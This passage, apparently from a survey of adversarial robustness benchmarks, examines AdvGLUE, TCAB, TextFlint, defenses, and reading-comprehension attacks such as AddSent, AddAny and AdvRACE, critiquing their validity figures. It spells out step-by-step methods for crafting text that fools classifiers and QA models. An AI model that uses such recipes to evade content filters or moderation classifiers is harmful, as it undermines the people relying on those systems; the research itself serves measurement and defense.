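4. **Human check.** Show each remaining example to five crowd workers, and keep it only if at least four of them agree on the original label.

The workers first had to label 20 ordinary GLUE examples with at least 85% accuracy. Of 100 who tried, 70 qualified for SST-2 but only 33 for MNLI.

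Wang and colleagues used a similar process for attacks that rewrite whole sentences. They then added texts containing irrelevant material, such as a random web address or the words "and true is true", and examples that people had written for earlier test sets. They did not filter either group further. The finished test set has 4,978 examples, 1,420 of them for SST-2. Word-level attacks produced only about half of the examples, both overall and for SST-2, so a model's AdvGLUE score also depends on how it handles rewritten sentences, distractions and difficult reasoning.

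AdvGLUE's examples do not have to be grammatical. Its page *The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST-2)* shows a sentence that originally described a film as "far less funny than the original". The attack replaced "less" with "smaller", which changed the prediction from negative to positive. "Far smaller funny than the original" is ungrammatical, but a reader can still tell that the writer was disappointed, so the example keeps its negative label. It would fail the grammar and non-suspicion constraints that Morris and colleagues describe.

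### The claim that 90% of examples are invalid

Wang and colleagues report a filter rate for each attack, meaning the share of its successful examples that they discarded. TextFooler fooled the surrogates on 95.38% of the SST-2 sentences they had classified correctly. Counting only the examples that survived all the filters, its success rate was 8.97%. The filter rate is therefore

1 − 8.97/95.38 = 0.906, or 90.6%.

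The paper's abstract states that around 90% of the examples from most attacks either change the meaning or mislead human annotators as well. The filter rate does not measure this, because most of the discarded examples never reached an annotator. The appendix gives the share of each attack's successful examples that was lost at each step. The last column of the table, calculated from those figures, gives the annotators' acceptance rate for the examples they saw.

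| Attack on SST-2 | Did not transfer | Too many words changed | Rejected by annotators | Kept | Accepted by annotators, of those they saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 63.6% | 11.1% | 16.0% | 9.4% | 37% |
| SememePSO | 58.9% | 14.7% | 17.2% | 9.3% | 35% |
| BERT-Attack | 66.9% | 12.0% | 10.9% | 10.2% | 48% |
| CompAttack | 53.6% | 19.9% | 13.1% | 13.4% | 50% |
| TextBugger | 64.9% | 22.4% | 2.8% | 10.0% | 78% |

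The automatic filters removed 74.6% of TextFooler's successes, and the annotators removed another 16.0%. In most of the cases the annotators rejected, fewer than four of them agreed on any label. The annotators agreed on a different label for only 5.4% of TextFooler's successes. The paper's main text gives a range of around 60% to 80% for the examples removed by the automatic filters, but the appendix figures are higher, between 73% and 90% depending on the attack and the task.

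An example that fails to transfer can still be valid, since it may exploit a weakness that the other two surrogates lack. Nobody checked the labels of the examples that the automatic filters removed, so the fraction of all successes that were valid is unknown.

The 37% acceptance rate for TextFooler is not a good estimate of that share either. If an edit turns a positive sentence into a negative one, all three surrogates should change their predictions, so the transfer filter probably raises the proportion of invalid examples. The limit on changed words probably lowers it, because it removes the most heavily edited texts.

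TextBugger has almost the same filter rate as TextFooler, but for different reasons. Annotators accepted more than three-quarters of the TextBugger examples they saw, and they agreed with each other more often than they did on TextFooler examples. Before the human filtering, Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.50 for TextBugger and 0.20 for TextFooler.

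Wang and colleagues call TextBugger the most effective and valid of the attacks. On SST-2, TextFooler had a slightly higher success rate after filtering, but TextBugger had the highest of any word-level attack on the other four tasks. This is probably because readers can still recognize a word with a typo in it, such as "bybble" for "bubble" or "hu ge" for "huge", and recover its meaning. A wrong synonym gives them no sign of the word it replaced.

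The paper also reports that a randomly chosen annotator agreed with the majority on 87% of the final SST-2 examples. This is weaker evidence of quality than it seems, because Wang and colleagues had already dropped every example on which fewer than four of the five annotators agreed, so the expected figure could hardly be below 80%.

### The 2021 scores

Wang and colleagues trained several models on GLUE's ordinary training data and tested them on both benchmarks. The table gives the results for the large versions of six models.

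| Model | GLUE average | AdvGLUE average | SST-2 in GLUE | SST-2 in AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.76 | 33.68 | 93.23 | 33.03 |
| ELECTRA | 93.16 | 41.69 | 97.13 | 58.59 |
| RoBERTa | 91.44 | 50.21 | 95.99 | 58.52 |
| T5 | 90.39 | 56.82 | 95.53 | 60.56 |
| ALBERT | 91.87 | 59.22 | 95.18 | 66.83 |
| DeBERTa | 92.67 | 60.86 | 96.33 | 57.89 |

Every model's average score was more than 30 points lower on AdvGLUE than on GLUE. ELECTRA had the highest average on GLUE but the second-lowest on AdvGLUE, so accuracy on ordinary text was a poor predictor of AdvGLUE scores.

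BERT's 33% on SST-2 is worse than guessing, partly because of how Wang and colleagues chose the examples. They kept an attack's output only if it fooled all three surrogates, so the surrogates would score 0% on those examples. The BERT and RoBERTa models in the table are new copies, trained with different random seeds. Averaged over the five tasks, the new BERT labeled 42% of the TextFooler examples correctly and the new RoBERTa 57%. Many of the examples therefore depend on quirks of a particular training run, even though they fooled all three surrogates.

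AdvGLUE's test set also leaves out the sentences on which an attack failed, so its scores are not after-attack accuracies. TextFooler's filtered examples cover only 9% of the SST-2 sentences that the surrogates had classified correctly. If those were the only successful edits, a model with 93% accuracy would have an after-attack accuracy of about 85% (0.93 × 0.91). The real figure is lower, because the filters also removed valid examples. Even so, a score of 33% on AdvGLUE does not mean an attacker can flip two-thirds of a model's answers with checked examples.

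Training methods intended to make models more robust helped little. The best of them, SMART, raised RoBERTa's average from 50.21 to 53.71 but lowered BERT's from 33.68 to 30.29. FreeLB, which adds noise to word embeddings during training, left RoBERTa's average almost unchanged at 50.47.

The latest entry on the AdvGLUE website's leaderboard is from July 2022, and the top score is 65.45. At first, the organizers kept the test examples secret and ran submitted models themselves. They released the test set with its labels in January 2024, so web text used to train models since then may include the answers.

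Researchers still use AdvGLUE to test language models that answer prompts. *aiXamine* (2025), a safety-testing system for such models, includes 576 prompts from AdvGLUE. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025), one model's accuracy fell from 100% on a set of SST-2 sentences to 86.3% on AdvGLUE's versions of them. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) uses a successor called AdvGLUE++.

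### TCAB: a large collection without filtering

Unlike AdvGLUE, *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022) kept every successful attack. It applied 12 attack methods, including HotFlip, DeepWordBug, TextFooler and BAE, to classifiers based on BERT, RoBERTa and a similar model, XLNet, across three sentiment datasets and three datasets of abusive comments. With at most 500 queries per text, the attacks produced 1,504,607 successful examples, about 300 times as many as in AdvGLUE's test set.

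Crowd workers then checked 5,581 examples, with five workers rating the sentiment or toxicity of each on a scale from 1 to 5. In the two-label sentiment data, an example kept its original label if the median rating was on the same side of the midpoint as that label. A text that workers found neutral therefore counted as having lost its label, even if its sentiment had not reversed.

| Dataset | Examples that kept their label |
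|---|---|
| Tweets about climate change | 48.3% |
| IMDB | 52.4% |
| SST-2 | 50.7% |
| Wikipedia comments | 81.2% |
| Hatebase (hate speech and offensive language) | 80.7% |
| Civil Comments (comments from news sites) | 81.3% |

About 51% of the sentiment examples and 81% of the abuse examples kept their labels. Asthana and colleagues did not first filter for transfer, so these figures estimate how often attacks preserve the label more directly than AdvGLUE's filter rate does. They do not support the claim that 90% of examples are invalid. However, the two projects used different attacks and standards, and requiring four of five people to agree is stricter than using a median.

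In one of the invalid examples, an attack changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic", and the model correctly changed its prediction from negative to positive. DeepWordBug instead changed "amateurish" to "aateurish", which fooled the same model without changing the opinion. Abusive comments may keep their labels more often because they tend to contain several offensive words, or because a disguised insult is still recognizable.

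A model that always agreed with the human raters would get only about half of TCAB's sentiment examples right if it were scored against the original labels. But Asthana and colleagues built TCAB to train programs that detect an attack and identify its method, not to measure robustness. An attack leaves traces whether or not it preserves the label. Their baseline program distinguished altered from unaltered texts with an average accuracy of 91.7%. It identified the attack 66.7% of the time, compared with about 8% for guessing among the 11 attacks and "no attack".

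Detectors may also fail on attacks that are missing from their training data. In *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, Tuck and Verma (2026) generated new adversarial examples against RoBERTa and DeBERTa and trained a detector that hides important words one at a time and measures how far the text's vector moves. The vector usually moves further for adversarial examples than for unaltered text. When trained on DeepWordBug's typos, the detector had an F1 score of 0.94 on similar typos but only 0.65 on BERT-Attack's word substitutions.

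### TextFlint: edits made without querying the target

*TextFlint* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021) collects edits that a program can make without querying the model under test, whereas attacks choose edits that make a particular model fail. The toolkit has 20 general transformations, such as adding typos or swapping synonyms, and 60 more for particular tasks. It covers 12 tasks and provides 6,903 ready-made test sets built from 24 existing datasets. It also includes 16 attacks from TextAttack for users who want to search for a model's weaknesses.

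Synonym swaps do far less damage when they aren't chosen to fool the model. TextFlint's swaps lowered BERT's accuracy on MNLI from 84.5% to 77.5%, while TextFooler had a 95% success rate against BERT on MNLI in tests by Morris and colleagues. The two tools use different rules for choosing synonyms, but much of the gap probably comes from TextFooler's search for swaps that fool the model. TextFlint's synonym test therefore estimates how well a model handles ordinary variation in wording, and TextFooler's estimates how well it withstands a deliberate attack.

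Some of the largest drops in accuracy came from edits that change the correct answer. In one of TextFlint's tasks, a model judges a restaurant review's sentiment toward a particular item. One transformation turns "Tasty burgers, and crispy fries" into "Terrible burgers, but crispy fries" and asks about the burgers. BERT's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 37.2%, mostly because it did not change its answer when it should have. This failure is serious, but it is the reverse of an adversarial example, in which a model changes its answer when it should not.

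Another transformation reverses the opinion about the fries, but the task is still to classify the opinion about the burgers, so the correct answer stays the same. It lowered BERT's accuracy from 90.6% to 52.5%. The two tests suggest that BERT's predictions often depended on the overall tone of the review instead of the opinion about the item. A version of BERT that also received the name of the item did much better on the reversed burgers, at 62.6%, but only slightly better on the reversed fries, at 57.0%.

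Gui and colleagues had three people rate 100 pairs of original and altered texts for each transformation in each task. They rated grammar and plausibility, meaning whether a text is reasonable and could come from a native speaker. On the restaurant reviews, imitating the errors of scanning software (writing "l1ke" for "like") lowered the average grammar rating from 4.15 to 3.12 out of 5, while synonym swaps hardly changed it.

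These ratings do not measure whether the labels are still correct. Replacing words with their antonyms lowered plausibility only from 4.09 to 4.03, because "the food was awful" is as natural as "the food was delicious". The reliability of TextFlint's labels therefore depends on the methods that produce the edits.

### Rerunning attacks on defended models

Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, compared defenses by attacking each defended model separately. Earlier papers had tested their defenses against different attacks under different rules, so their results were not comparable. Li and colleagues applied the same limits to every attack:

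- The similarity between the original and altered texts had to be at least 0.84, measured with the Universal Sentence Encoder.
- Each word could have at most 50 substitutes.
- The attack could change at most 30% of the words in a news item and 10% of those in an IMDB review.
- The number of queries could not exceed 50 times the number of words in the text.

TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack were run on 1,000 texts from each dataset. The table shows the accuracy of BERT and some of its defended versions on unaltered news items, followed by their accuracies after attack.

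| Defense | AG's News, no attack | AG's News, TextFooler | AG's News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | 27.2% | 10.3% |
| Training on adversarial examples | 94.4% | 38.6% | 42.9% | 19.0% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 43.9% | 29.4% |
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 39.3% | 39.5% |
| RanMASK | 91.7% | 37.9% | 49.5% | 22.0% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 41.8% | 45.3% |

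During training, FreeLB moves the word embeddings a very small distance in the direction that raises the loss. Li and colleagues' own method, FreeLB++, removes the limit on that distance and takes more steps, so the model trains on larger changes. FreeLB++ was the best defense against TextFooler and also improved accuracy on unaltered text. RanMASK did better against BERT-Attack on news, so the ranking of defenses depends on the attack.

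Accuracy under attack also depends on whether the defender knows the attacker's synonyms. Several defenses train with a list of synonyms, and their developers had often tested them against attackers who used the same list. Li and colleagues gave the attacker and defender different lists, since a real attacker can use any words. When they let SAFER, one of these defenses, use the attacker's list, its after-attack accuracy against TextFooler on AG's News rose from 31.8% to 46.6%.

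SAFER and RanMASK also showed how a defense can appear robust by hiding information from the attacker. Both run the classifier on many randomly altered copies of the text and combine the outputs. The results in the table use the average of these outputs. When SAFER instead counts the predicted label for each copy as one vote, its after-attack accuracy against TextFooler rises from 31.8% to 78.6%, with no change in accuracy on unaltered text.

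With voting, nearly all the copies usually yield the same label, and replacing one word rarely changes any votes. A score-based attack such as TextFooler then gets almost no information about which substitutions help, and it discards words that might have worked in combination. The higher accuracy may therefore show only that the search failed. A label-only attack would be a fairer test. Li and colleagues recommend averaging the outputs when testing new defenses.

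*destroR* applies the same approach to sentiment classifiers for Bangla. It trains five models on each of four datasets, hardens them with adversarial examples and then attacks them again. The attacks are TextFooler, BAE and three of its own, which paraphrase a sentence, translate it into English and back, or replace an important word using a masked language model.

BAE was the most successful attack, fooling the hardened models 54.2% of the time on average, compared with 32.1% for TextFooler, 21.5% for back-translation and 15.3% for paraphrasing. The attack that replaces important words almost never succeeded. BAE may lead partly because some of its replacements change the correct label, as often happened in the English reviews that Dyrmishi and colleagues tested.

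Of the five models, MuRIL, which was trained on many Indian languages, best resisted every attack that had any real success. BAE fooled it 40.2% of the time, compared with 64.2% for BanglishBERT, the weakest. The authors had expected models built for Bangla to be more robust, and suggest that MuRIL's broader vocabulary may explain its advantage. Training on all the types of attack worked slightly better than training on paraphrases alone, with BAE succeeding 51.7% of the time instead of 56.2%. The paper gives no comparable results for the models before this training, so the total benefit of the training is unknown.

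### What static test sets and fresh attacks measure

A static test set measures whether a model makes the same mistakes as the surrogates, which can give very different results from a fresh attack that searches for mistakes in the model itself. Jin and colleagues' convolutional network correctly classified most of the IMDB reviews that had fooled BERT, so it would have looked robust on a test set built from those reviews, but it failed completely when TextFooler attacked it directly.

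A high score on a static test set is weak evidence of robustness because nobody has searched for edits that fool the model being tested. AdvGLUE's transfer filter makes this evidence weaker by removing examples that fool only one surrogate. The remaining examples are useful for comparing models because they show weaknesses that several models share, but an attacker can also exploit weaknesses that only the target has.

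Running a new attack on each model finds such weaknesses, but each model is then tested on different texts, usually with unchecked labels. This can make a good defense look worse than it is. If a defended model resists close synonyms, the attack tries more drastic substitutes, and more of the successful examples may be texts whose correct label has changed. To compare two defenses fairly, researchers would need people to check a sample of the successful examples against each one. People need to check the labels in a static test set only once.

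Static test sets also require far fewer model runs. Testing a model on AdvGLUE's SST-2 examples takes 1,420 runs, one per example. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, TextFooler needed an average of 317 queries per news item against undefended BERT, or about 317,000 for 1,000 items, and more against most of the defended models. Hiding a model's probabilities, as the voting defenses do, also doesn't interfere with a static test set, because the examples already exist.

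Choosing examples because they fool certain surrogates may also be unfair to models similar to them. Wang and colleagues credit Bowman and Dahl with the objection that a model could top the leaderboard simply by making different errors from the surrogates. They reply that the examples exploit weaknesses shared by many models, and point out that ELECTRA, which was not a surrogate, had a lower average score than RoBERTa.

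That average combines tasks with very different results. ELECTRA scored far below RoBERTa on MNLI and RTE, but the two were level on SST-2, and ELECTRA was about five points ahead on QNLI and four on QQP. T5's results fit the objection better, since it scored one point lower than RoBERTa on GLUE and almost seven points higher on AdvGLUE. T5 may be more robust, or it may just make different mistakes from the BERT and RoBERTa models used to select the examples. Running the same attacks directly on T5 and RoBERTa would help settle which is right.

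## Test sets for question answering

A small edit to a passage can remove the fact that answers a question about it. *Evaluating Neural Model Robustness for Machine Comprehension* (Wu, Arendt and Volkova, 2021) gives an example from the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD. In the original paragraph, the football player Demaryius Thomas had 105 receptions, and the question was who led the Broncos with that many. A paraphrasing program rewrote the sentence and left out the receptions. The model then changed its answer from Thomas to a teammate, but a human reader would no longer have had the evidence either.

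A movie review usually expresses its opinion in several places, so its label can still be correct after a word is replaced with a bad synonym. But a question-answering passage may state a fact only once, and in SQuAD the answer consists of words from the passage, so replacing one of them can delete the correct answer. Many question-answering benchmarks therefore add text instead of substituting words, or misspell words in ways a reader can correct.

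### AddSent and AddAny

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) adds one sentence to the end of each SQuAD paragraph and changes nothing else. The correct answer stays correct as long as the new sentence does not contradict it.

Jia and Liang's sentences exploit what they call overstability, in which a model treats two statements with different meanings as the same. For example, a model may treat a statement about Tesla moving to Chicago in 1880 the same as one about Tadakatsu moving there in 1881. Synonym attacks exploit a different weakness, in which a model treats two texts with the same meaning as different.

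Their main attack, AddSent, builds the sentence from the question:

1. Change what the question asks. Replace nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, and names and numbers with nearby words in an embedding space. A question about which ABC division handles domestic television distribution becomes one about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. Choose a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list covering 26 types. In this case it is "Central Park".
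3. Combine the two into a statement, using about 50 grammatical rules: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Ask five crowd workers to correct the sentence independently, and three others to remove any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the correct answer.

AddSent tries every surviving version on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. A variant called AddOneSent picks a version at random, so it needs no access to the model.

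AddAny instead adds ten words that need not form a sentence. It starts with random common words and goes through the ten positions in random order. At each position, it tries 20 other common words and every word in the question, and keeps the word that gives the lowest value of

expected F1 = Σ p(a) × F1(a)

Here p(a) is the probability the model assigns to answer a, and F1(a) measures the word overlap between a and the correct answer. AddAny therefore needs the model's probabilities but not its gradients, which the universal triggers for SQuAD described earlier require.

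The search stops when the top answer shares no words with the correct one. If three passes fail, it adds four new random starting sequences and runs three more passes on all five. For a ten-word question, each pass over one sequence takes about 300 queries, so the whole search can take about 5,400 queries.

The table gives F1 scores on 1,000 SQuAD questions, where 100 means every answer is exactly right. AddCommon is a version of AddAny that can use words from the question only if they are common.

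| Added text | Match-LSTM, single model | BiDAF, ensemble | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | 80.0 | 92.6 |
| AddSent | 27.3 | 34.2 | 79.5 |
| AddOneSent | 39.0 | 46.9 | 89.2 |
| AddAny | 7.6 | 2.7 | – |
| AddCommon | 38.9 | 52.6 | – |

AddSent lowered the average F1 score of sixteen published models from 75.4 to 36.4. Jia and Liang had not used twelve of these models while developing the attack, so its success does not depend on tuning it to particular systems. In their tests of AddAny on four models, the average F1 score fell to 6.7.

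The human score of 79.5 exaggerates how much AddSent confuses people. It counts the worst result from up to five versions of each question, so the occasional mistakes people make even on unaltered text pull it down. The fall of 3.4 points on AddOneSent is a fairer measure. When people got a question wrong only after AddSent had altered the paragraph, they took their answer from the added sentence 27.3% of the time, compared with 96.6% for the models. Jia and Liang also checked 100 of the AddSent paragraphs that had fooled BiDAF and found only one in which the added sentence could be read as answering the question.

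BiDAF resisted AddSent more often when the question repeated a phrase from the paragraph. The question and paragraph shared a four-word sequence in 41.5% of the cases where the model stayed correct and 21.0% of those where it failed. The model also failed less often on short questions, because changing one of their few content words could make the added sentence irrelevant. Both patterns suggest that the model was largely matching words.

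AddSent's sentences transferred well between models, but AddAny's word strings did not. Strings made to fool a single BiDAF model reduced its F1 score to 4.8, while the single Match-LSTM model still scored 58.4 on them. AddAny therefore needs a new search against each model to produce very low scores.

### AdvRACE

*Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2020) introduces AdvRACE, a static test set of multiple-choice questions. AdvRACE contains four altered versions of the same 4,934 questions from the test set of RACE, a collection of reading-comprehension questions from examinations. Si, Yang and colleagues made these versions without searching for edits that fool a particular model.

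**Added sentences.** This version of AddSent uses the wrong options already written for each question instead of a list of fake answers:

1. Replace the nouns and numbers in the question with nearby words in an embedding space.
2. Replace one adjective, adverb or verb with its antonym. Changing only one avoids confusing double negatives.
3. If neither step changed anything, which happened for 28.9% of questions, insert "not".
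4. Attach one of the wrong options to the altered question.
5. Insert the result at a random place in the passage.
6. Repeat the process with different replacement words and another wrong option.

One passage describes Everett asking a town councilor, Mr. Hanson, to pay for a skateboard park. The question is what Everett was trying to persuade Hanson to do. AddSent inserted a sentence about a man named Zimmerman trying to "dissuade Mr. Morrison to build an art centre for children". The art center is one of the wrong options, and the inserted sentence is about different people, so the correct answer stays the same.

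**Letter swaps.** The program swaps two neighboring letters inside a word, turning "parking" into "pakring". It skips stop words and words shorter than four letters. Of the rest, it alters only words in the question and words that the passage shares with the question or its options. This changed 7.1% of the words. Si and colleagues had tried misspelling every word, but that made some of the text hard for people to read.

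**Options extracted from the passage.** Si and colleagues inserted the correct answers into the training passages and trained a version of ALBERT, one of the four models they later tested, to find them. They then ran it on test passages without inserting the answers, so the spans it marked were plausible but usually wrong. They replaced the three wrong options with three of its top 20 choices that shared few words with each other or with the correct answer.

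A language model wrote 50 candidate wrong answers from the passage and question, and the program kept three that differed enough from one another.

The table shows each model's accuracy. Professional annotators also answered 50 questions from each set and could mark a question as unanswerable. The "valid" column gives the share they found understandable and answerable.

| Test set | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet | ALBERT | Valid | Annotators' accuracy |
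|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.5% | 83.7% | 79.9% | 86.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Added sentences | 25.5% | 62.3% | 54.1% | 69.2% | 98% | 89.8% |
| Letter swaps | 48.8% | 69.4% | 63.4% | 73.0% | 100% | 94.0% |
| Extracted options | 32.9% | 48.8% | 44.0% | 52.0% | 98% | 95.9% |
| Generated options | 56.3% | 68.9% | 64.7% | 70.9% | 98% | 93.9% |

With added sentences, BERT did no better than guessing among four options. The stronger models lost less accuracy, but the extracted options cut even ALBERT's by 34 points.

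The validity figures are good but come from small samples. If 5% of a test set were invalid, a sample of 50 would still contain at most one invalid item about 28% of the time. Si and colleagues attribute the annotators' mistakes to ordinary human error. But the annotators made none on the unaltered sample, so the added sentences may have misled them slightly.

Extracted options can also come too close to the correct answer. In one passage, a boy comes home crying with "zeroes" on his Chinese spelling test. The official answer is that he failed the Chinese exam, but many readers would also accept the option the model chose, "'zeroes' on his Chinese spelling test", which was taken from the passage.

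### Why AdvRACE leaves out word replacement

Si and colleagues also replaced words using SememePSO, the swarm attack that takes its substitutes from HowNet. They ran it against RoBERTa, with a small population and only five rounds because the passages were long, then tested the other models on the altered questions.

| Model | Original | After word replacement | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
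| RoBERTa (target of the attack) | 83.7% | 70.7% | 13.0 |
| BERT | 68.5% | 64.2% | 4.3 |
| XLNet | 79.9% | 74.7% | 5.2 |
| ALBERT | 86.0% | 80.5% | 5.5 |

According to its appendix, the paper dropped word replacement because it did much less damage to models other than RoBERTa, and the benchmark was meant not to favor or penalize particular models. Word replacement was not dropped for making the questions invalid. Replacing words at random did not work either.

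Paraphrasing was rejected because it left some questions without a valid answer. A program that rewrote the passages' sentences lowered every model's accuracy by 9 to 12 points, but annotators found 15 of 50 sampled questions unanswerable. In 13 of those, the passage had lost key information.

### Training on the altered questions

Training on these attacks raises scores on the same attacks, largely because models learn how the test was built. Jia and Liang added uncorrected AddSent sentences to BiDAF's training data, and its F1 score on AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. They then changed the fake answers in the test and moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph. On this version, the retrained model scored 39.2 and the original 34.3. The retrained model had probably learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers.

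Si and colleagues found a similar problem with RoBERTa. After training on passages with AdvRACE's added sentences, the model correctly answered 88.0% of questions about such passages, more than the 82.1% it scored on unaltered ones. To find out why, they inserted the question and its *correct* answer into each passage, which should make the task easier. The ordinary model scored 95.8%, but the retrained model scored 19.7%. Apparently it had learned to avoid any option that appeared next to a copy of the question.

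The replaced options also made the answer easier to guess. When Si and colleagues trained and tested RoBERTa on the options alone, it chose correctly 39.8% of the time on the original data, 73.8% with extracted options and 83.7% with generated ones. Random guessing would give 25%. High scores after training on these sets are therefore poor evidence of better reading comprehension.

Training with gradient-based noise avoids teaching a model these patterns, but it does not solve the problem either. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) reports that such training gave BERT its best scores on AddSent and AddOneSent, mainly because the model had improved on SQuAD in general.

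### Characters, words and paraphrases compared

Wu, Arendt and Volkova compared three ways of altering SQuAD passages that left the answer's words unchanged. They replaced 25% of the characters with look-alikes from other alphabets, replaced 25% of the words with their nearest neighbors in an ordinary embedding space, or paraphrased every sentence that did not contain the answer. They did not search for the most harmful edits. Two annotators then judged whether 100 altered passages had kept their meaning.

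| Change to the passage | BERT's errors, ordinary training | BERT's errors, trained on altered passages | Passages that kept their meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,732 | – | – |
| Look-alike characters | 4,028 | 1,856 | Indistinguishable from the originals |
| Neighboring words | 2,981 | 2,941 | 65% |
| Paraphrased sentences | 1,766 | 1,966 | 83% |

The look-alike characters more than doubled BERT's errors, but training on them removed nearly all the damage, because a model can learn that two characters stand for the same letter. Training hardly helped with the replaced words, since a model can't recover a fact that the passage no longer contains. In one passage, the program changed "microscopic conservative forces" to "insects conservative troops". Wu, Arendt and Volkova concluded that replacing 25% of the words was not aggressive enough. But the replacements had already changed the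 meaning of 35% of the passages, and a stronger version would probably spoil more.

Paraphrasing did little harm until the researchers tailored it to the model. They removed words one at a time to find the five that mattered most to BERT, then made the paraphraser avoid them. This lowered BERT's F1 score on 1,000 questions from 90.0 to 84.6. The Demaryius Thomas passage comes from this experiment, so at least part of the drop reflects missing evidence. The human ratings cover only the ordinary paraphrases.

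### Renaming people and places

A program can replace a name without deleting evidence if it changes every mention in the same way. *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming* (Yan, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) does this for answers that are people, organizations or places. Its results are averages over five random renamings, so they measure how well models handle unfamiliar names rather than deliberate attacks. The table shows how often BERT gave exactly the right answer.

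| Dataset | Original names | Real names from databases | Random strings of letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 81.2% | 78.8% | 76.9% |
| Natural Questions | 64.4% | 62.1% | 59.0% |
| HotpotQA | 60.0% | 54.9% | 49.5% |
| SearchQA | 69.5% | 50.2% | 23.6% |
| TriviaQA | 73.4% | 50.4% | 25.4% |

The large drops on SearchQA and TriviaQA probably come from how their creators collected the data. They used a program to pair each question with text that contained the answer, whether or not the text supported it, while people marked the answers in the passages of the other three datasets. A model trained on such pairs may learn that Jack Higgins is a British author and choose his name whenever a question asks for one. Renaming him makes this knowledge useless, but if the passage does not support the answer, a human reader could not answer the renamed question either. Yan and colleagues found that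 their program had identified and replaced names correctly in 87% to 97% of sampled cases, but this does not show whether the questions were still answerable.

Changing place names lowered accuracy the most, perhaps because the training data contained fewer of them. On TriviaQA, renaming places cut BERT's accuracy from 76.4% to 40.1%. BERT also scored lower on TriviaQA with people's names from China (44.8%) than with names from the United States (54.6%).

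In *Evaluating the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, Siro and Ajayi (2023) replaced the names of people, organizations, nationalities and three kinds of place in SQuAD 2.0 with African names from Wikidata. SQuAD 2.0 is a version of SQuAD that adds questions with no answer in the accompanying paragraph. They made the same change in the paragraph, question, answer and title. DeBERTa's exact-match accuracy fell from 88.1% to 84.1%, RoBERTa's from 85.1% to 81.6% and BERT's from 80.8% to 79.3%.

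BERT's overall loss was small because its accuracy fell from 79.4% to 71.5% on answerable questions but rose from 82.3% to 87.1% on unanswerable ones. It replied more often that there was no answer, which is correct for about half the questions in this test. The paper also states that large models were affected less than smaller versions of the same models, but in its results the large version of each model lost more points, although it still finished with the higher score.

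Some of the errors may come from the renaming itself. In a sample of 50 paragraphs, the program replaced 89% of people's names correctly. It also chose each replacement separately, which can break a connection between names. For example, the sentence about the Normans giving their name to Normandy became one about the Aremu giving theirs to Nairobi.

### Edits made by Wikipedia's editors

Researchers design all these edits, so the edits may not resemble the changes that real text undergoes. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) argue in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* that tests built on such edits can miss the weaknesses that matter in practice. They took their edits from Wikipedia's revision history instead. For each benchmark passage, they looked for a version that an editor had changed, and kept the questions whose listed answers still appeared in the new text.

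These natural edits lowered SQuAD scores very little. Across sixteen BERT-type models, F1 fell by at most 1.0% of its original value on SQuAD 1.1 and 1.5% on SQuAD 2.0. Larger prompted language models were usually just as stable, and a few scores rose.

To find harder cases, the researchers selected questions that at least one BERT-type model had answered correctly before an edit and incorrectly after it. This gave 234 questions from SQuAD 1.1 and 442 from SQuAD 2.0. The table shows how often other models' responses contained the correct answer or, for unanswerable questions, indicated that there was no answer.

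| Model | SQuAD 1.1, original | SQuAD 1.1, edited | SQuAD 2.0, original | SQuAD 2.0, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.2% | 85.9% | 80.1% | 75.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91.0% | 83.3% | 51.6% | 47.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.6% | 73.9% | 61.3% | 55.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 92.3% | 81.6% | 80.5% | 74.2% |

All four models date from 2024 or earlier. They did worse on the edited passages even though the researchers had not used these models to select the questions, so some of the difficulty is shared between quite different models. But the selection exaggerates the effect of natural edits. For each pair of passages, the program counted the BERT-type models' failures with each version treated as the original, then kept whichever labeling gave more failures on the "edited" version, so the "edited" passage can be the older one.

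Choosing questions because models failed them also favors questions whose evidence was removed by the edit. People checked 210 natural edits that had fooled at least one BERT-type model on SQuAD 2.0 and found that 86% of the questions still had the correct answer. If the other 14% is also the share of invalid questions among the 234 from SQuAD 1.1, about 33 of those are invalid, which is more than the equivalent of 17 questions by which GPT-4o's score fell.

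One valid failure closely resembles an AddSent example. A paragraph listed notable graduates of the University of Chicago, and the question asked which of them had been chief executive of Goldman Sachs. An editor added more names, including a former chief operating officer of the bank. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B then gave the operating officer's name instead of the correct answer, Jon Corzine.

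Natural edits lowered scores more on harder datasets, even when the edits were not selected for causing failures. Averaged over 13 language models, scores fell by 22% of their original value on DROP, which requires arithmetic and other numerical reasoning, by 11% to 13% on three sets of questions that people had written to make earlier models fail, and by 5% on HotpotQA. Some of the DROP answers may no longer be correct, since changing one number in a passage can change the result of a calculation. The human check covered only SQuAD 2.0.

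Training on synthetic edits also helped BERT-type models handle natural ones, sometimes more than training on natural edits did. This weakens the case against using synthetic edits as training data. With either kind of training, models still scored lower on edited passages than on the originals. After training on natural edits, DeBERTa's F1 score on the selected SQuAD 1.1 questions was 91.8 for the original passages and 81.5 for the edited ones.

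## Test sets for named entity recognition

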